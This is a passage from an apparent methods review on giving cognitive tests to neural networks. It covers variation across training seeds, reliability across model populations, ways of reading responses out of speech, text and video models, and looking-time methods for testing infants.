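The last two kinds of repetition involve no retraining. A program usually draws each word of a language model's answer at random according to the model's probabilities, so the answer can change from one attempt to the next. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each of 100 items right, its score will vary between attempts with a standard deviation of 4 points. A thousand attempts would measure the model's average very precisely but would not show how a second instance would score. The 500 runs of each model in Li and colleagues' shopping questionnaire were of this kind.

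Rewording a question tests whether the score depends on its incidental features. Jung and colleagues found a sensitivity to answer order that repeating the original prompt would not have revealed.

Error bars computed over several seeds may not include the variation that comes from retraining a model. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, studied whether video generators represent physics internally. They trained simple classifiers to tell possible from impossible films using the models' internal states. On IntPhys and a similar benchmark, the classifiers were right about 81% of the time for the best video generator, compared with 71% for V-JEPA 2, a model trained to predict what happens in videos. The error bars cover five seeds, but the video models were already trained and did not change between seeds. The bars therefore show how stable the measurement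 is for these particular models, but not whether a retrained generator would beat a retrained V-JEPA 2.

### Experiments with many instances

Retraining affects scores most on the kind of test that psychologists like to use. McCoy, Min and Linzen found in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) that instances of a model that perform alike on ordinary items can differ greatly on items that probe grammar. They started from one trained copy of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, and trained it further 100 separate times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small added classifier varied between runs.

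The researchers then used HANS, a set of items that defeats shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence follows if it reuses the same words. Guessing would score 50% on the three HANS rows below:

| Items | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items, similar to the training data | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 66% | 19% |
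| "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" does not imply "The artists saw the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| "The student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 4% | 1% |

A researcher who tested only one instance could have concluded that BERT is hopeless at telling who visited whom, or that it does so moderately well, depending on the instance. The last row shows that consistency doesn't prove competence. All 100 instances failed the passive sentences, a highly replicable result that reflects a shared shortcut.

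On the ordinary items, two instances gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. All 100 instances were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 items and all were wrong on 526, some of which probably have incorrect labels. The item variance in the worked example measures these shared successes and failures.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that the instances would differ even more if BERT itself were new each time. Sellam and colleagues tested this by training BERT from the beginning with 25 seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the data order. They then trained each of the 25 on various tasks several times and compared how often two models gave the same answer:

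| Task | Same original BERT | Different BERTs |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | 91.5% | 89.7% |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| The same, on HANS items that defeat shortcuts | 88.3% | 81.9% |

The suspicion was right, and the extra disagreement was again largest on the HANS items, where accuracy varied by nearly 20 points depending on the original seed. Jordan found a similar pattern in vision. Among 1,000 instances of an image classifier, the real differences had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches, which the training data did not resemble. Many cognitive tests also use unfamiliar material, such as odd sentences or films of impossible events. A small spread on a standard benchmark therefore doesn't justify skipping retraining before giving a model a cognitive test.

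Scores can also fall into separate clusters, and then the average describes no instance well. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that trained 100 instances of each of six network types on sentences compatible with two different grammatical rules. Some types always settled on the same rule. Other types split, with some instances strongly preferring one rule and the rest strongly preferring the other. If half the instances follow each rule, their average score looks like that of a learner that follows neither.

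Other tests vary for reasons that are harder to identify. Sellam and colleagues measured how closely a model's assumptions about who "he" or "she" refers to matched the real gender balance of 60 occupations. The 25 BERTs' accuracy was fairly stable (62.6%, with a spread of about 1.2 points), but the correlation with the real gender balance ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Part of this variation came from the final stage of training, which they repeated five times for each BERT. If the original seed had made no difference, the five-run averages would have had a standard deviation of 0.05. It was 0.11, so the original seed accounts for about 80% of the variance in these averages.

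To draw conclusions from such data, Sellam and colleagues resample both seeds and items. They draw 25 seeds at random from the 25, allowing repeats, draw items in the same way, and recalculate the result, typically 1,000 times. They used this method to compare two ways of training BERT on text with swapped pronouns, one of which appeared to reduce the correlation more. The advantage reversed in 13% of the resamples, compared with 0.5% when they resampled only the seeds and about 5% when they resampled only the items. Resampling only the seeds, which ignores the choice of occupations, would have made the advantage look far more certain than it was.

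The *PolyPythias* project of van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to models that predict the next word, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but individual answers varied. On multiple-choice science questions, Cohen's kappa for agreement between instances of the same size settled at about 0.5. On a test with two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two instances gave the same answer to 75% of the items. Two instances can therefore have the same score while differing on a quarter of their answers, and a claim about which items are hard for "the model" may apply to only one of them.

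Two of the ten largest models became unstable during training, and their accuracy fell more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. None of the 40 smaller models did this. A researcher who trained only one model of the largest size would have had a one-in-five chance of studying an unstable one.

The tests included BLiMP's items on gender agreement, which the models began to learn between training steps 100 and 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues saw much more variation between seeds on two tests of gender stereotypes. They suspect this is due more to unreliable tests, with too few or badly written items, than to real differences in bias. The occupation results from the 25 BERTs suggest that some such differences are real, so researchers need to estimate separately, for each test, how much variation comes from the seeds and how much from the items.

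Networks with equal scores can still differ internally. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, changed only the initial weights of vision networks. The networks classified images about equally well, but their intermediate and higher layers represented the images in substantially different ways. A test that reads a response from a network's internal states may therefore give different readings for two instances with the same accuracy.

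The size of the spread also depends on which training stage researchers repeat. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked*, a 2020 study of five models that combine images and text, repeated the final training stage ten times for each model on two tasks. The standard deviation averaged only 0.3 points, but the best and worst runs were often a point or more apart, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models.

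### Whether a seed resembles a person

Twenty-five instances of a model share an architecture and all their training data, so they are not equivalent to 25 participants in an experiment, who differ in their genes and in what they have heard. The closest human equivalent would be identical twins who had exactly the same experiences, perhaps in a different order.

The analogy can therefore mislead in statistical tests. With a standard deviation of 0.15 points, as in Jordan's fully trained classifiers, the average of 25 instances has a standard error of 0.03 points. Judged by that error alone, a gap of 0.1 points from the human average would look statistically significant. But training on another child's input might move the machine's average by several points, and adding more seeds would not reveal this.

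The evidence is mixed on whether copies of a model with the same experience resemble each other more than people do. McCoy and colleagues point out that, on Chomsky's account, children reach similar grammars despite hearing very different speech, while the BERT instances in their study learned different things from the same sentences. People disagree about some constructions, such as "the car needs washed", but all competent English speakers know who visited whom in "The doctor visited the lawyer".

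The answer also depends on how researchers measure resemblance. Earlier vision studies counted how often two observers made the same errors and found that networks agreed with each other much more than people did. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* instead compares the evidence underlying each choice. By this measure, different networks were not significantly more alike than two monkeys were, although networks of the same family resembled each other more than networks of different families did.

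A better imitation of a group of children would vary the experience too. A researcher could take recordings from ten children's homes and train three seeds on each, giving 30 instances. The variance between them then has two parts:

variance between instances = variance due to the recordings + variance due to seeds

The three instances that share a child's recordings differ only by seed, so researchers can estimate the variation due to seed and subtract it. This design suits Dupoux's puzzle of why children develop at a similar pace despite hearing very different amounts of speech. If the amount of recorded speech varies as much as children's real input does, the model's pace of development should vary as little as theirs. Genetic differences are harder to imitate. Researchers could vary the network's size or learning rate, but nobody knows how much variation in these settings would correspond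 to the differences between children.

Even when seeds are poor substitutes for people, researchers can still use them as originally intended, to check whether a result comes from the learning procedure or from an accident of one training run.

### Models that exist only once

Developers usually train a frontier model once because a second run would cost too much. Researchers can assess that particular model, but they cannot measure how much the result would vary if the same training were repeated.

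To support claims about the model itself, researchers can sample its answers repeatedly, reword the prompts and add new items. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose profiling a single AI agent in roughly this way, using sets of probes, deliberate changes to the conditions and monitoring over time. They tie each profile to a version of the agent, which is sensible because a developer may update a model between two test sessions. This approach treats the model as an individual, much as a clinician tests one patient, rather than as a sample from a population.

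When a learner trained with many seeds is compared with a single model, Sellam and colleagues advise treating the single model as a fixed point, calculating a confidence interval for the learner and reporting where the single model falls relative to it. This method can't explain why the two differ. In their own comparison, the 25 new BERTs beat the original by 1.9 to 2.9 points on a test of answering questions about a passage. The original may have been an unlucky instance, or its training may have differed slightly from that of the new models, but a single original model is not enough to tell which.

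Jordan's work offers a way to estimate part of the missing variation without retraining. For tests with two options, the variance between instances on a finite test is approximately

error rate / (2 × number of items).

For a model that gets 80% of 1,000 items right, the error rate is 0.2, and the formula gives a variance of 0.0001, or a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The formula predicted the variation very accurately across 511 two-way classifications of CIFAR-10 pictures. It assumes that an answer chosen by 70% of instances, for example, is right 70% of the time, and that the instances have nearly the same ability. Both assumptions fail on HANS, where most instances chose the wrong answer and their scores differed widely. The formula's estimate is therefore best treated as a rough minimum on a cognitive test.

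Researchers can also retrain smaller versions of the same architecture. Van der Wal and colleagues found that measures of how linguistic information develops during training followed very similar paths in models of different sizes, with average correlations between 0.94 and 0.99. But the smaller models' accuracy alone would not have predicted the unstable runs, which appeared only at the largest size. The researchers could identify these runs by applying a statistical description of the smaller models' weights to the larger ones, but doing so reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when most of the computation for the larger run was already done. Their largest model is also very small by current standards. They mention a set of ten models with seven billion parameters that Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained from different seeds, which are closer to current sizes but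 still smaller.

Repeating only the last stage of training, as McCoy and colleagues did, takes less compute than repeating all of it. The comparison between runs that start from the same BERT and runs that start from different ones suggests that this method underestimates the variation, especially on unfamiliar items. A frontier model's score on a cognitive test is therefore stronger evidence about that model than about what its architecture and training data generally produce.

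### Copies of one learner and different models

Some studies report very high reliability for machines because they compare many different models. Gignac and Ilić (2025), in *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks*, used the results of 591 language models on three large benchmarks to select about 60 questions from each. The benchmarks test whether models can choose a plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to (Winogrande) and solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The reliability of the short tests, measured by coefficient omega (an index of internal consistency), was 0.96 for Winogrande and 0.99 for the other two.

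These values are higher than those of most of the human tests in the previous section, but the 591 models probably also differ more in ability than most groups of people. As in Krajcsi's reaction-time example, a wide spread raises reliability even if the measurement is no more precise. In the invented table below, the test and its error stay the same and only the group changes:

| Group | Standard deviation of true scores | Standard deviation of error | Reliability |
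|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, from weak to strong | 25 points | 5 points | 0.96 |
| Models of similar strength | 5 points | 5 points | 0.50 |
| Copies of one model with different seeds | 1 point | 5 points | 0.04 |

If the error variance is the same in both groups, one can convert a reliability r from a wide group to a narrower one:

new reliability = 1 − (1 − r) × (observed variance in the wide group / observed variance in the narrow group)

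If the standard deviation of observed scores in the narrow group is a fifth of the original, the variance is a twenty-fifth. A reliability of 0.99 then falls to 1 − 0.01 × 25 = 0.75, and one of 0.96 falls to zero.

The high coefficients support using the short tests to rank a broad range of models, which saves a great deal of computing. But scores on the short and full versions correlated at only about 0.90. Given reliabilities of 0.96 for the short version and nearly 1 for the full one, the scores would correlate at about 0.98 if both versions measured exactly the same ability. The two versions may weight skills differently, or the relation between their scores may not be linear.

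Gignac and Ilić also hope that such short tests will allow direct comparisons between AI and people, since human intelligence tests often have only 15 to 60 items. For such comparisons, the error in points matters more than the reliability coefficient. With an error of 5 points, as in the table, a model with a true score of 60% could easily score 52% or 68% on another set of 60 questions, whether the reliability among models is 0.96 or 0.04. The human scores need their own estimate, because people may differ less than the models do and may make errors on different items. To compare a learning procedure with children, researchers also need to measure the variation between copies of that learner, which they cannot get from the results of 591 different models.

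## Reading a response out of a machine

A network trained to predict speech takes in a sound wave and produces lists of numbers. It has no way to answer "same" or "different", and it was not trained to. Networks that predict text or video have the same limitation, because they compute what is likely to come next, while a cognitive test requires a choice or a rating. The researcher therefore has to add a task interface, which turns the network's internal states into a response. Every score then reflects both the network and the interface, so a badly chosen interface can hide an ability the network has or supply one it lacks.

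### Distances between sounds

The ABX test measures how well a machine separates two categories of sound. Each item has three recordings. A and X belong to the same category, such as "apa", and B belongs to another, such as "aba". The machine gets the item right if its representation of X is closer to that of A than to that of B. In *fastabx*, Poli, Chemla and Dupoux (2025) trace the method to matching tasks in human psychophysics, so people can take a version of it too.

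The computation for one triple has four steps:

1. Run each recording through the network, which represents it as a sequence of vectors, for example one for every hundredth of a second.
2. Align X with A, because speakers hold sounds for different lengths of time. A procedure called dynamic time warping pairs up the moments, in order, so that the total distance is as small as possible.
3. Average the distances between the paired vectors. The usual distance is the angle between them.
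4. Do the same for X and B, and compare the two averages.

In this invented triple, each vector has only two numbers, so we can describe it by its direction:

| Recording | Directions of successive vectors |
|---|---|
| X ("apa") | 15°, 20°, 70° |
| A ("apa") | 10°, 80° |
| B ("aba") | 10°, 40° |

The best alignment pairs the first two moments of X with the first moment of the other recording, and the last with the last:

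d(a, x) = (5 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 8.3°

d(b, x) = (5 + 10 + 30) / 3 = 15°

X is closer to A, so the machine is right. The error rate for two categories is the share of such triples that it gets wrong, with ties counting as half:

e(A, B) = 1 / (n_A(n_A − 1)n_B) × Σ { 1[d(b, x) < d(a, x)] + ½ · 1[d(b, x) = d(a, x)] }

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of recordings in each category, and the sum covers every choice of two different recordings a and x from A and one recording b from B. Three recordings of "apa" and two of "aba" give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 triples. If x is closer to b than to a in two of them and equally close to both in a third, the error is 2.5 / 12, or 21%, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers then swap the roles of the two categories, average the results, and repeat for all pairs of sounds in the test.

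ABX needs no training because it only compares distances already in the representation. It also doesn't depend on the representation's scale, since doubling every distance leaves the closer recording closer. Researchers can therefore compare networks that use different numbers of dimensions, or even ones that output discrete codes.

In the within-speaker version, one person says all three recordings. In the across-speaker version, A and B come from one person and X from another, so the machine has to match the speech sound despite a change of voice. Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues (2020), in *The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021*, report these error rates on clear recordings of audiobooks:

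| Representation | Within speaker | Across speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard acoustic features, no learning | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Small network trained on 100 hours of speech | 6.2% | 8.2% |
| Large network trained on 6,000 hours | 3.4% | 4.2% |

Changing the speaker nearly doubles the error of the plain acoustic features but raises the large network's error by less than a percentage point. The across-speaker score is therefore better evidence of learning than the within-speaker score. Two recordings of "apa" in the same voice are physically similar, so a machine that has learned nothing still gets 89% of the within-speaker triples right.

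The researcher still has to decide where in the network to measure. Nguyen and colleagues trained a 12-layer language model on the output of the large network and ran ABX on every layer. The within-speaker error was 47.4% at the fourth layer and 3.3% at the twelfth. Someone who measured only the fourth layer would have concluded that the model could hardly tell one sound from another.

The standard test also covers less than its name suggests. Dunbar, Bernard and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2021* that the three recordings always share the same neighbouring sounds. A speaker of English represents the "b" in "aba" and "ibi" as the same consonant, but a machine can do well on "apa" and "aba" without doing so.

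### Probabilities of words and sentences

For words and sentences, researchers usually compare the probabilities a model assigns. The ZeroSpeech 2021 challenge, in which participants built language models from audio alone, included two such tests. In sWUGGY, the model receives recordings of a real word and a made-up word, such as "brick" and "blick". In sBLIMP, a spoken adaptation of BLiMP, it receives recordings of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, such as "dogs eat meat" and "dogs eats meat". The model is correct if it assigns the higher probability to the real word or the grammatical sentence.

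A speech model has no words to which it could assign probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues therefore sorted the network's vectors into 50 clusters, replaced each moment of speech with the number of its cluster, and trained a language model on the resulting strings. A model that reads from left to right gives a string of units q₁ … q_T the probability

P(q₁ … q_T) = P(q₁) × P(q₂ | q₁) × … × P(q_T | q₁ … q_T₋₁).

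BERT fills gaps and has no direct formula for the probability of a whole sequence. The interface hides a stretch of units, computes its probability given everything around it, moves the gap along and repeats, then multiplies the results. The product is only a "pseudo-probability", because the stretches can overlap, and its value depends on the gap's length and how far it moves each time. Accuracy on sWUGGY was 59.1% with gaps of five units moved five at a time, and 72.5% with gaps of 15 units moved one at a time. Changing only the interface raised accuracy by 13 points, more than the 10-point difference between the weakest and strongest of the four baseline systems.

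Nguyen and colleagues chose the made-up words so that frequency would not give the answer away. For each real word, a program proposed several made-up ones, all with a similar syllable structure. A sampling procedure then picked among them so that the real word had the more common sounds, and the more common pairs of sounds, in about half of the items. A first version achieved this balance overall, but counting sounds still worked better for short and frequent words, so the team repeated the procedure separately for each band of length and frequency.

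Nguyen and colleagues' best system got 75.5% of the sWUGGY pairs right, and did better on frequent words and on long ones. They suggest that length helps because a short non-word such as "tup" could still turn into "tuple" or "tupperware", whereas "rhanoceros" stops being a possible word early on. An average over all lengths therefore reflects both the system's knowledge of words and how many real words resemble each item.

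The balancing worked less well for sentences. On the development items of sBLIMP, the same system scored 56.1%, and a model that uses only word frequency scored 54.4%. The frequency model scored 75% and 65% on two of the twelve types of grammar and close to 50% on the rest. The system beat it on nine types, for example by 61% to 50% on determiner-noun agreement. But without that breakdown, an overall score of 56% is poor evidence of grammatical knowledge.

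Improvement at one level of the benchmark doesn't always carry over to another, either. In *Speech Representation Learning Combining Conformer CPC with Deep Cluster*, Maekaku, Chang and colleagues (2021) added a second round of training that reduced a small network's within-speaker ABX error from 6.2% to 3.9%, but its sWUGGY score fell slightly, from 66.2% to 64.9%. Neither interface can replace the other, because ABX measures how well a network separates sounds and sWUGGY measures how well it recognizes words.

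When two options contain different numbers of units, the longer one tends to have a lower probability, because each extra unit multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Many researchers correct for this by dividing the log-probability by the number of units, which can reverse the result. Suppose one sentence has 8 units and a log-probability of −24, and another has 9 units and −25.2. The first has the higher total, but the second has the higher average, −2.8 against −3.

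Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, scored 19 text models on 1,444 minimal pairs, with and without a correction for length. Standard Ukrainian requires a special form of a name when a speaker addresses someone, so Oleh becomes "Olezhe". The models gave this form the higher probability in only 15% of pairs. The form is slightly longer on average, and dividing by length raised the figure to 32%. On ordinary subject-verb agreement, however, the same correction lowered accuracy from 95% to 89%. The correction therefore introduces its own errors, and a researcher who tries both methods and reports the better result is using the answer key to choose the scoring method.

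Some low scores reflect common usage. Babarytskyi and colleagues took their answer key from reference works, and the phrases that models most often got "wrong" were those for which many Ukrainians use the non-standard form.

### Prediction error as surprise

For a video model, researchers replace an infant's looking time with prediction error: the model sees the beginning of a film, predicts the rest, and gets a surprise score equal to the distance between prediction and outcome. V-JEPA 2 predicts its own internal representation of the coming frames rather than their pixels, so

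surprise = distance(predicted representation, actual representation).

The model passes an item if its surprise is higher for the impossible film than for the possible counterpart. This interface needs no labels or instructions, and it suits models trained to predict. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) cites Garrido and colleagues (2025), who found that prediction errors from V-JEPA models distinguished several types of possible and impossible events.

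But a film can be hard to predict for reasons other than physics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, separated physical impossibility from other sources of difficulty using an animated ball that drops towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the ball either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Stopping is physically possible only when the platform is there, and falling further is possible only through the gap. The researchers gave V-JEPA 2 the first 12 frames of each film and measured its average prediction error over the other 36.

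Stopping produced the higher average error in both settings. The table gives the results for 256 versions of the scene in their original colours:

| Setting | Possible | Impossible | Error for impossible minus possible | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | stops | falls | −0.0067 | 27.1% |
| Gap | falls | stops | +0.0069 | 80.7% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of possible films that the test accepts and the share of impossible films that it rejects. Hristov and colleagues chose one threshold for surprise on 24 separate scenes and kept it fixed. Across both settings, balanced accuracy was 53.9%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The threshold rejected 69% of the possible films, including every film in which the ball simply landed on the platform.

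The interface is therefore not a valid test of whether a single film is possible, at least for this model and these scenes. Its score followed the ball's path rather than the physics. A researcher would have concluded that the model understood support after testing only gaps, or that it had learned the rule backwards after testing only platforms.

The matched sets of IntPhys offer some protection against the misleading effect of the path. If we add up the four cases as that test does, the impossible films exceed the possible ones by only 0.0069 − 0.0067 = 0.0002, so the effect almost disappears. The total gives no clear sign of sensitivity to support in either direction. This doesn't prove that the model contains no information about support, since its prediction error might not reflect what its representations contain.

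In further checks, Hristov and colleagues found that the error responds to other irrelevant features. They froze 192 videos of moving and colliding objects by repeating a single frame throughout each short segment. The frozen versions had a higher average error than the originals, although nothing surprising happens in a still picture. Shifting the colours of a whole segment lowered the error. For these checks, they used a smaller version of V-JEPA 2 and an implementation that processes the whole segment before predicting, so the results may not carry over to tests that hide the future entirely.

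Averaging over a whole film can also hide where the error comes from. Xu and Cai marked the places and moments at which each violation becomes visible and compared the error there with the error over the whole picture. For one V-JEPA model, partway through training on videos from cameras worn by young children, the two scores disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). Both scores were close to chance, with the whole-picture score right on 44% of pairs and the local one on 47%, so part of the disagreement may be noise.

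A similar model trained on other recordings from children shows the problem more clearly. On films about continuous motion, its accuracy fell from about 80% when prediction error was measured over the whole picture to 54% when it was measured only in the marked regions. Most of its apparent success therefore depended on prediction errors away from the violation. Restricting the measurement doesn't always lower the score, though. A much larger model scored slightly higher with the marked regions (73%) than with the whole picture (68%). Researchers who study infants face a related problem, since total looking time doesn't show what the infant was looking at.

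### Asking the model

The simplest way to get a response from a text model is to ask a question such as "Which sentence is better, A or B?" This works even with commercial models whose probabilities are hidden, and people can answer the same question. But it tests more than the ability of interest, because the model also has to understand the question, compare the sentences and answer in the requested form.

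Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that prompting a model for judgments generally gave worse results than measuring its probabilities directly. The two methods also agreed less as the prompt moved further from next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a prompt does not prove that the model lacks the grammatical knowledge being tested.

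Newer experiments show that the result depends on the model and the material. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested 17 models of 0.6 to 35 billion parameters on how emphasis changes the meaning of a sentence. Suppose Mary gave her teacher and her friend a book each, and gave nobody anything else. Then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false, because her friend got one too. Pasternak used 282 pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

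All the models scored above chance when measured by probability. The small ones did better by probability than by prompt, but some larger ones did better by prompt. The best result, 95.3%, came from prompting the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 to choose between the two sentences, and was far higher than the model's probability score. Asking a yes-or-no question about one sentence at a time generally worked less well than offering a choice.

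Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely produce emphasis unprompted, so both sentences are improbable and the difference between them is hard to detect. When the sentences are part of the question, it no longer matters how likely the model is to write them. To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual marks with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$". Accuracy fell overall, but it fell more for probabilities than for forced choices. Forced choice significantly outperformed probability in twelve cases, up from five.

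*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which examines inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all", also reports an advantage for prompting. Nearly all the models scored higher by prompt than by direct probability. This is weaker evidence than Pasternak's because the study defined accuracy as the share of "true" responses over all the items, so a model that tended to answer "true" would score well without drawing any inference.

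Habits of this kind also affect choices between A and B. Babarytskyi and colleagues asked each question twice, swapping the order of the two sentences, and counted how often a model chose the same sentence both times. Choosing letters at random would give about 50%. Ten of the 19 models scored below 5%, so they nearly always gave the same letter whichever sentence it stood for. The four models above 60% had all been instruction-tuned, which means they were trained to follow requests.

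One 12-billion-parameter model chose the same sentence in both orders for only 19% of pairs, yet its prompted accuracy was 84.6%. The model's preference for one position probably does not explain that accuracy, although Babarytskyi and colleagues think it does, because their scoring method averages over the two orders. Suppose a model favours the letter A by 3 units of log-probability and the correct sentence by 1. The margin for the correct sentence is 3 + 1 = 4 when it is A and −3 + 1 = −2 when it is B. The model answers "A" both times, but the average margin is +1, so the item counts as correct. A constant preference for a letter cancels out and cannot by itself produce 84.6%. The averaged margins thus contain information about grammar that is not apparent from the model's actual answers.

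Of the four models that answered consistently, three showed no significant difference between the two methods, and the fourth scored 76.6% by probability and 73.1% by prompt. Hu and Levy's warning still holds for small models and for models without instruction tuning. These include most models trained on the amount of language a child hears. For capable models, when the gap between the methods is large, either one can give the higher score.

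Pasternak suggests that the two methods measure different abilities, roughly as production and comprehension differ in people. If so, a benchmark should use the method that matches the human task. Choosing between two printed sentences resembles a forced-choice prompt, while a record of what children say is closer to a probability. Alternatively, prompted answers may draw on facts about grammar that a model has read, as a person might remember a rule from a textbook. High accuracy alone can't rule this out.

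### Training a classifier

A researcher can also train a small program to find the answer in a network's internal states. This program is usually a linear classifier, or probe, which multiplies each number in the internal state by a weight and adds up the results. Training on labelled examples sets the weights, and the probe's outputs on new examples then serve as the test answers.

This can reveal information that prediction error misses. Hristov and colleagues trained such classifiers on films from IntPhys 2 and tested them on new scenes. Classifiers using V-JEPA 2's representations distinguished possible from impossible events with 57.9% accuracy. Those using representations from a model trained to reconstruct missing pixels scored 49.2%, and those using simple statistics of colour and movement scored 50.0%. The same kind of classifier was 97.7% accurate at identifying which of four colour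 or brightness treatments a film had received. V-JEPA 2's representations therefore contain a little information about whether an event is possible, but far more about how it looks. When the researchers used only films in their original colours, accuracy at distinguishing possible from impossible events fell to 54.8%, and the lead over the simple statistics was no longer statistically clear.

The labelled examples are also the main weakness of the method. V-JEPA 2 never received labels for possible and impossible events, but the classifier did, so the score partly reflects the classifier's training. Infants in looking experiments get no such training, so their scores are not directly comparable with the machine's, even if both get 58% of the items right.

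Even a successful classifier does not show that the network uses the information. Esmati and colleagues, whose classifiers reached about 81% on video generators, also added noise to one layer at a time while the generator was making a film. In two of their three generators, noise in early layers made the films least plausible, as measured by the classifiers. Yet the classifiers worked best on middle or later layers, so where information is easiest to read is a poor guide to where the generator depends on it.

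A failed classifier is just as hard to interpret. The information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract, or the researcher may have captured the wrong states. To test a generator on an existing film, Esmati and colleagues had to run its sampling process backwards. Accuracy fell from 82% with 100 steps to 57% with 20, even though 20 steps still reproduced the film with only a mild loss of quality.

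### Keeping the answer out of the interface

Few interfaces fully meet Dupoux's condition that they must not hint at the desired answer, but some could supply more of the answer than others. ABX fits no parameters to the labels, although the researcher may use the labels to choose a layer. A threshold for surprise is one number fitted to labelled films. A linear classifier for V-JEPA 2 has 1,408 weights, one for each number in the representation, and a more complex classifier could learn much of the task by itself.

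Fitting on one set of items and testing on another limits how much overfitting can inflate the score. Nguyen and colleagues chose the gap settings for sWUGGY on development items, and their best system scored almost the same on those as on the test items (75.6% and 75.5%). The two sets must not contain different versions of the same item. A classifier trained on a red version of a film may recognise the scene when tested on a blue version, so Hristov and colleagues kept all versions of a scene in the same set.

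A more direct check is to attach the interface to a system that has learned nothing. The random baseline in the ZeroSpeech challenge scored about 50% on ABX, sWUGGY and sBLIMP, as it should. But on a fourth test, which correlates a model's judgments of word similarity with people's, Dunbar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.06 for the random baseline and about 0.02 for two trained baselines on natural recordings. Differences that small between trained systems on this test therefore mean little.

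An untrained network is a stricter control than random numbers because its random weights still pass on some of the information in the recording or film. Xu and Cai tested their model before training and found accuracies near 50% on the original IntPhys films. After training on children's videos, its local scores were in the mid-50s, so training added about five points at most.

The raw input can also serve as a control. Esmati and colleagues trained classifiers on the compressed film that enters the video generator and got 50% accuracy, so the answer was not already easy to read from the input. This control doesn't show whether the generator's training made the difference, because a network of the same design with random weights might also rearrange the input in a way that helps the classifier. Finding out would require testing such a network.

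Pasternak's control removed the context from each question. Without knowing what Mary gave to whom, nobody can tell which word should be stressed, so accuracy should be 50%. Larger models scored slightly above that, which means that some sentences contained cues to the answer, for instance because speakers stress nouns more often than words like "the". Scores on the full items were much higher, so this bias explains only a small part of the result.

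For classifiers, researchers can add a control task that has no meaningful answer. Suppose a classifier learns to label recorded words as nouns or verbs. In the control task, each word gets an arbitrary label by the toss of a coin and keeps it in all its recordings. The classifier trains on some recordings and takes the test on others of the same words, so it can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Invented results for two classifiers on the same network might be:

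| Classifier | Nouns and verbs | Arbitrary labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Linear | 92% | 60% | 32 points |

The complex classifier scores higher, but it does almost as well when each word is assigned a random label, so the linear classifier gives better evidence that the network itself distinguishes nouns from verbs. Assigning a random label to each recording instead would not reveal this problem, because memorised labels would not help with new recordings and both classifiers would score 50%.

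## Giving adults, infants and machines the same task

An experimenter can tell an adult what to do, offer a few practice items and ask for full attention. Infants understand none of this, and machines follow instructions only if their developers trained them to. Researchers therefore cannot give all three the same instructions, but they should make sure that each test-taker faces the same question, has the information needed to answer it, and has a similar chance to get used to the material.

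### Testing infants without instructions

Most infant tests measure looking. Habituation relies on the fact that infants lose interest in what they have already seen or heard. To find out whether they can tell "ba" from "da", a researcher might:

1. Play "ba" repeatedly for as long as the infant looks at a pattern on a screen.
2. Repeat such trials until looking time falls below a set level, often half its starting value.
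3. Play "da" to one group of infants and more "ba" to another.
4. Compare how far looking time recovers in the two groups.

If the infants' interest recovers more in the "da" group, they can hear a difference between the recordings. They still may not treat the two sounds as different consonants, because a change of loudness or voice could produce the same recovery. No recovery is harder to interpret, since the infants may have missed the difference or may be tired. Some laboratories play a fixed number of repetitions instead of waiting for boredom. Infants who are still interested may then prefer the familiar sound, so the researcher cannot be sure in advance which sound they will prefer.

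The preferential looking method tests whether a child understands a word. Two pictures, say a dog and a shoe, appear side by side. The infant first looks at them freely, then a voice says "Look at the dog!", and a camera or eye tracker records where the infant looks. On other trials the voice names the shoe. The free period matters because an infant who likes dogs might look at the dog 60% of the time without knowing either word. If the share rises to 75% after "dog" and falls to 45% after "shoe", the words changed where the infant looked. Bergelson and Swingley (2012) found that infants of six to nine months look towards objects when someone names them, long before they can say the names. Success shows only that the infant can choose between these two pictures, so an infant who thinks "dog" means any animal would also pass.

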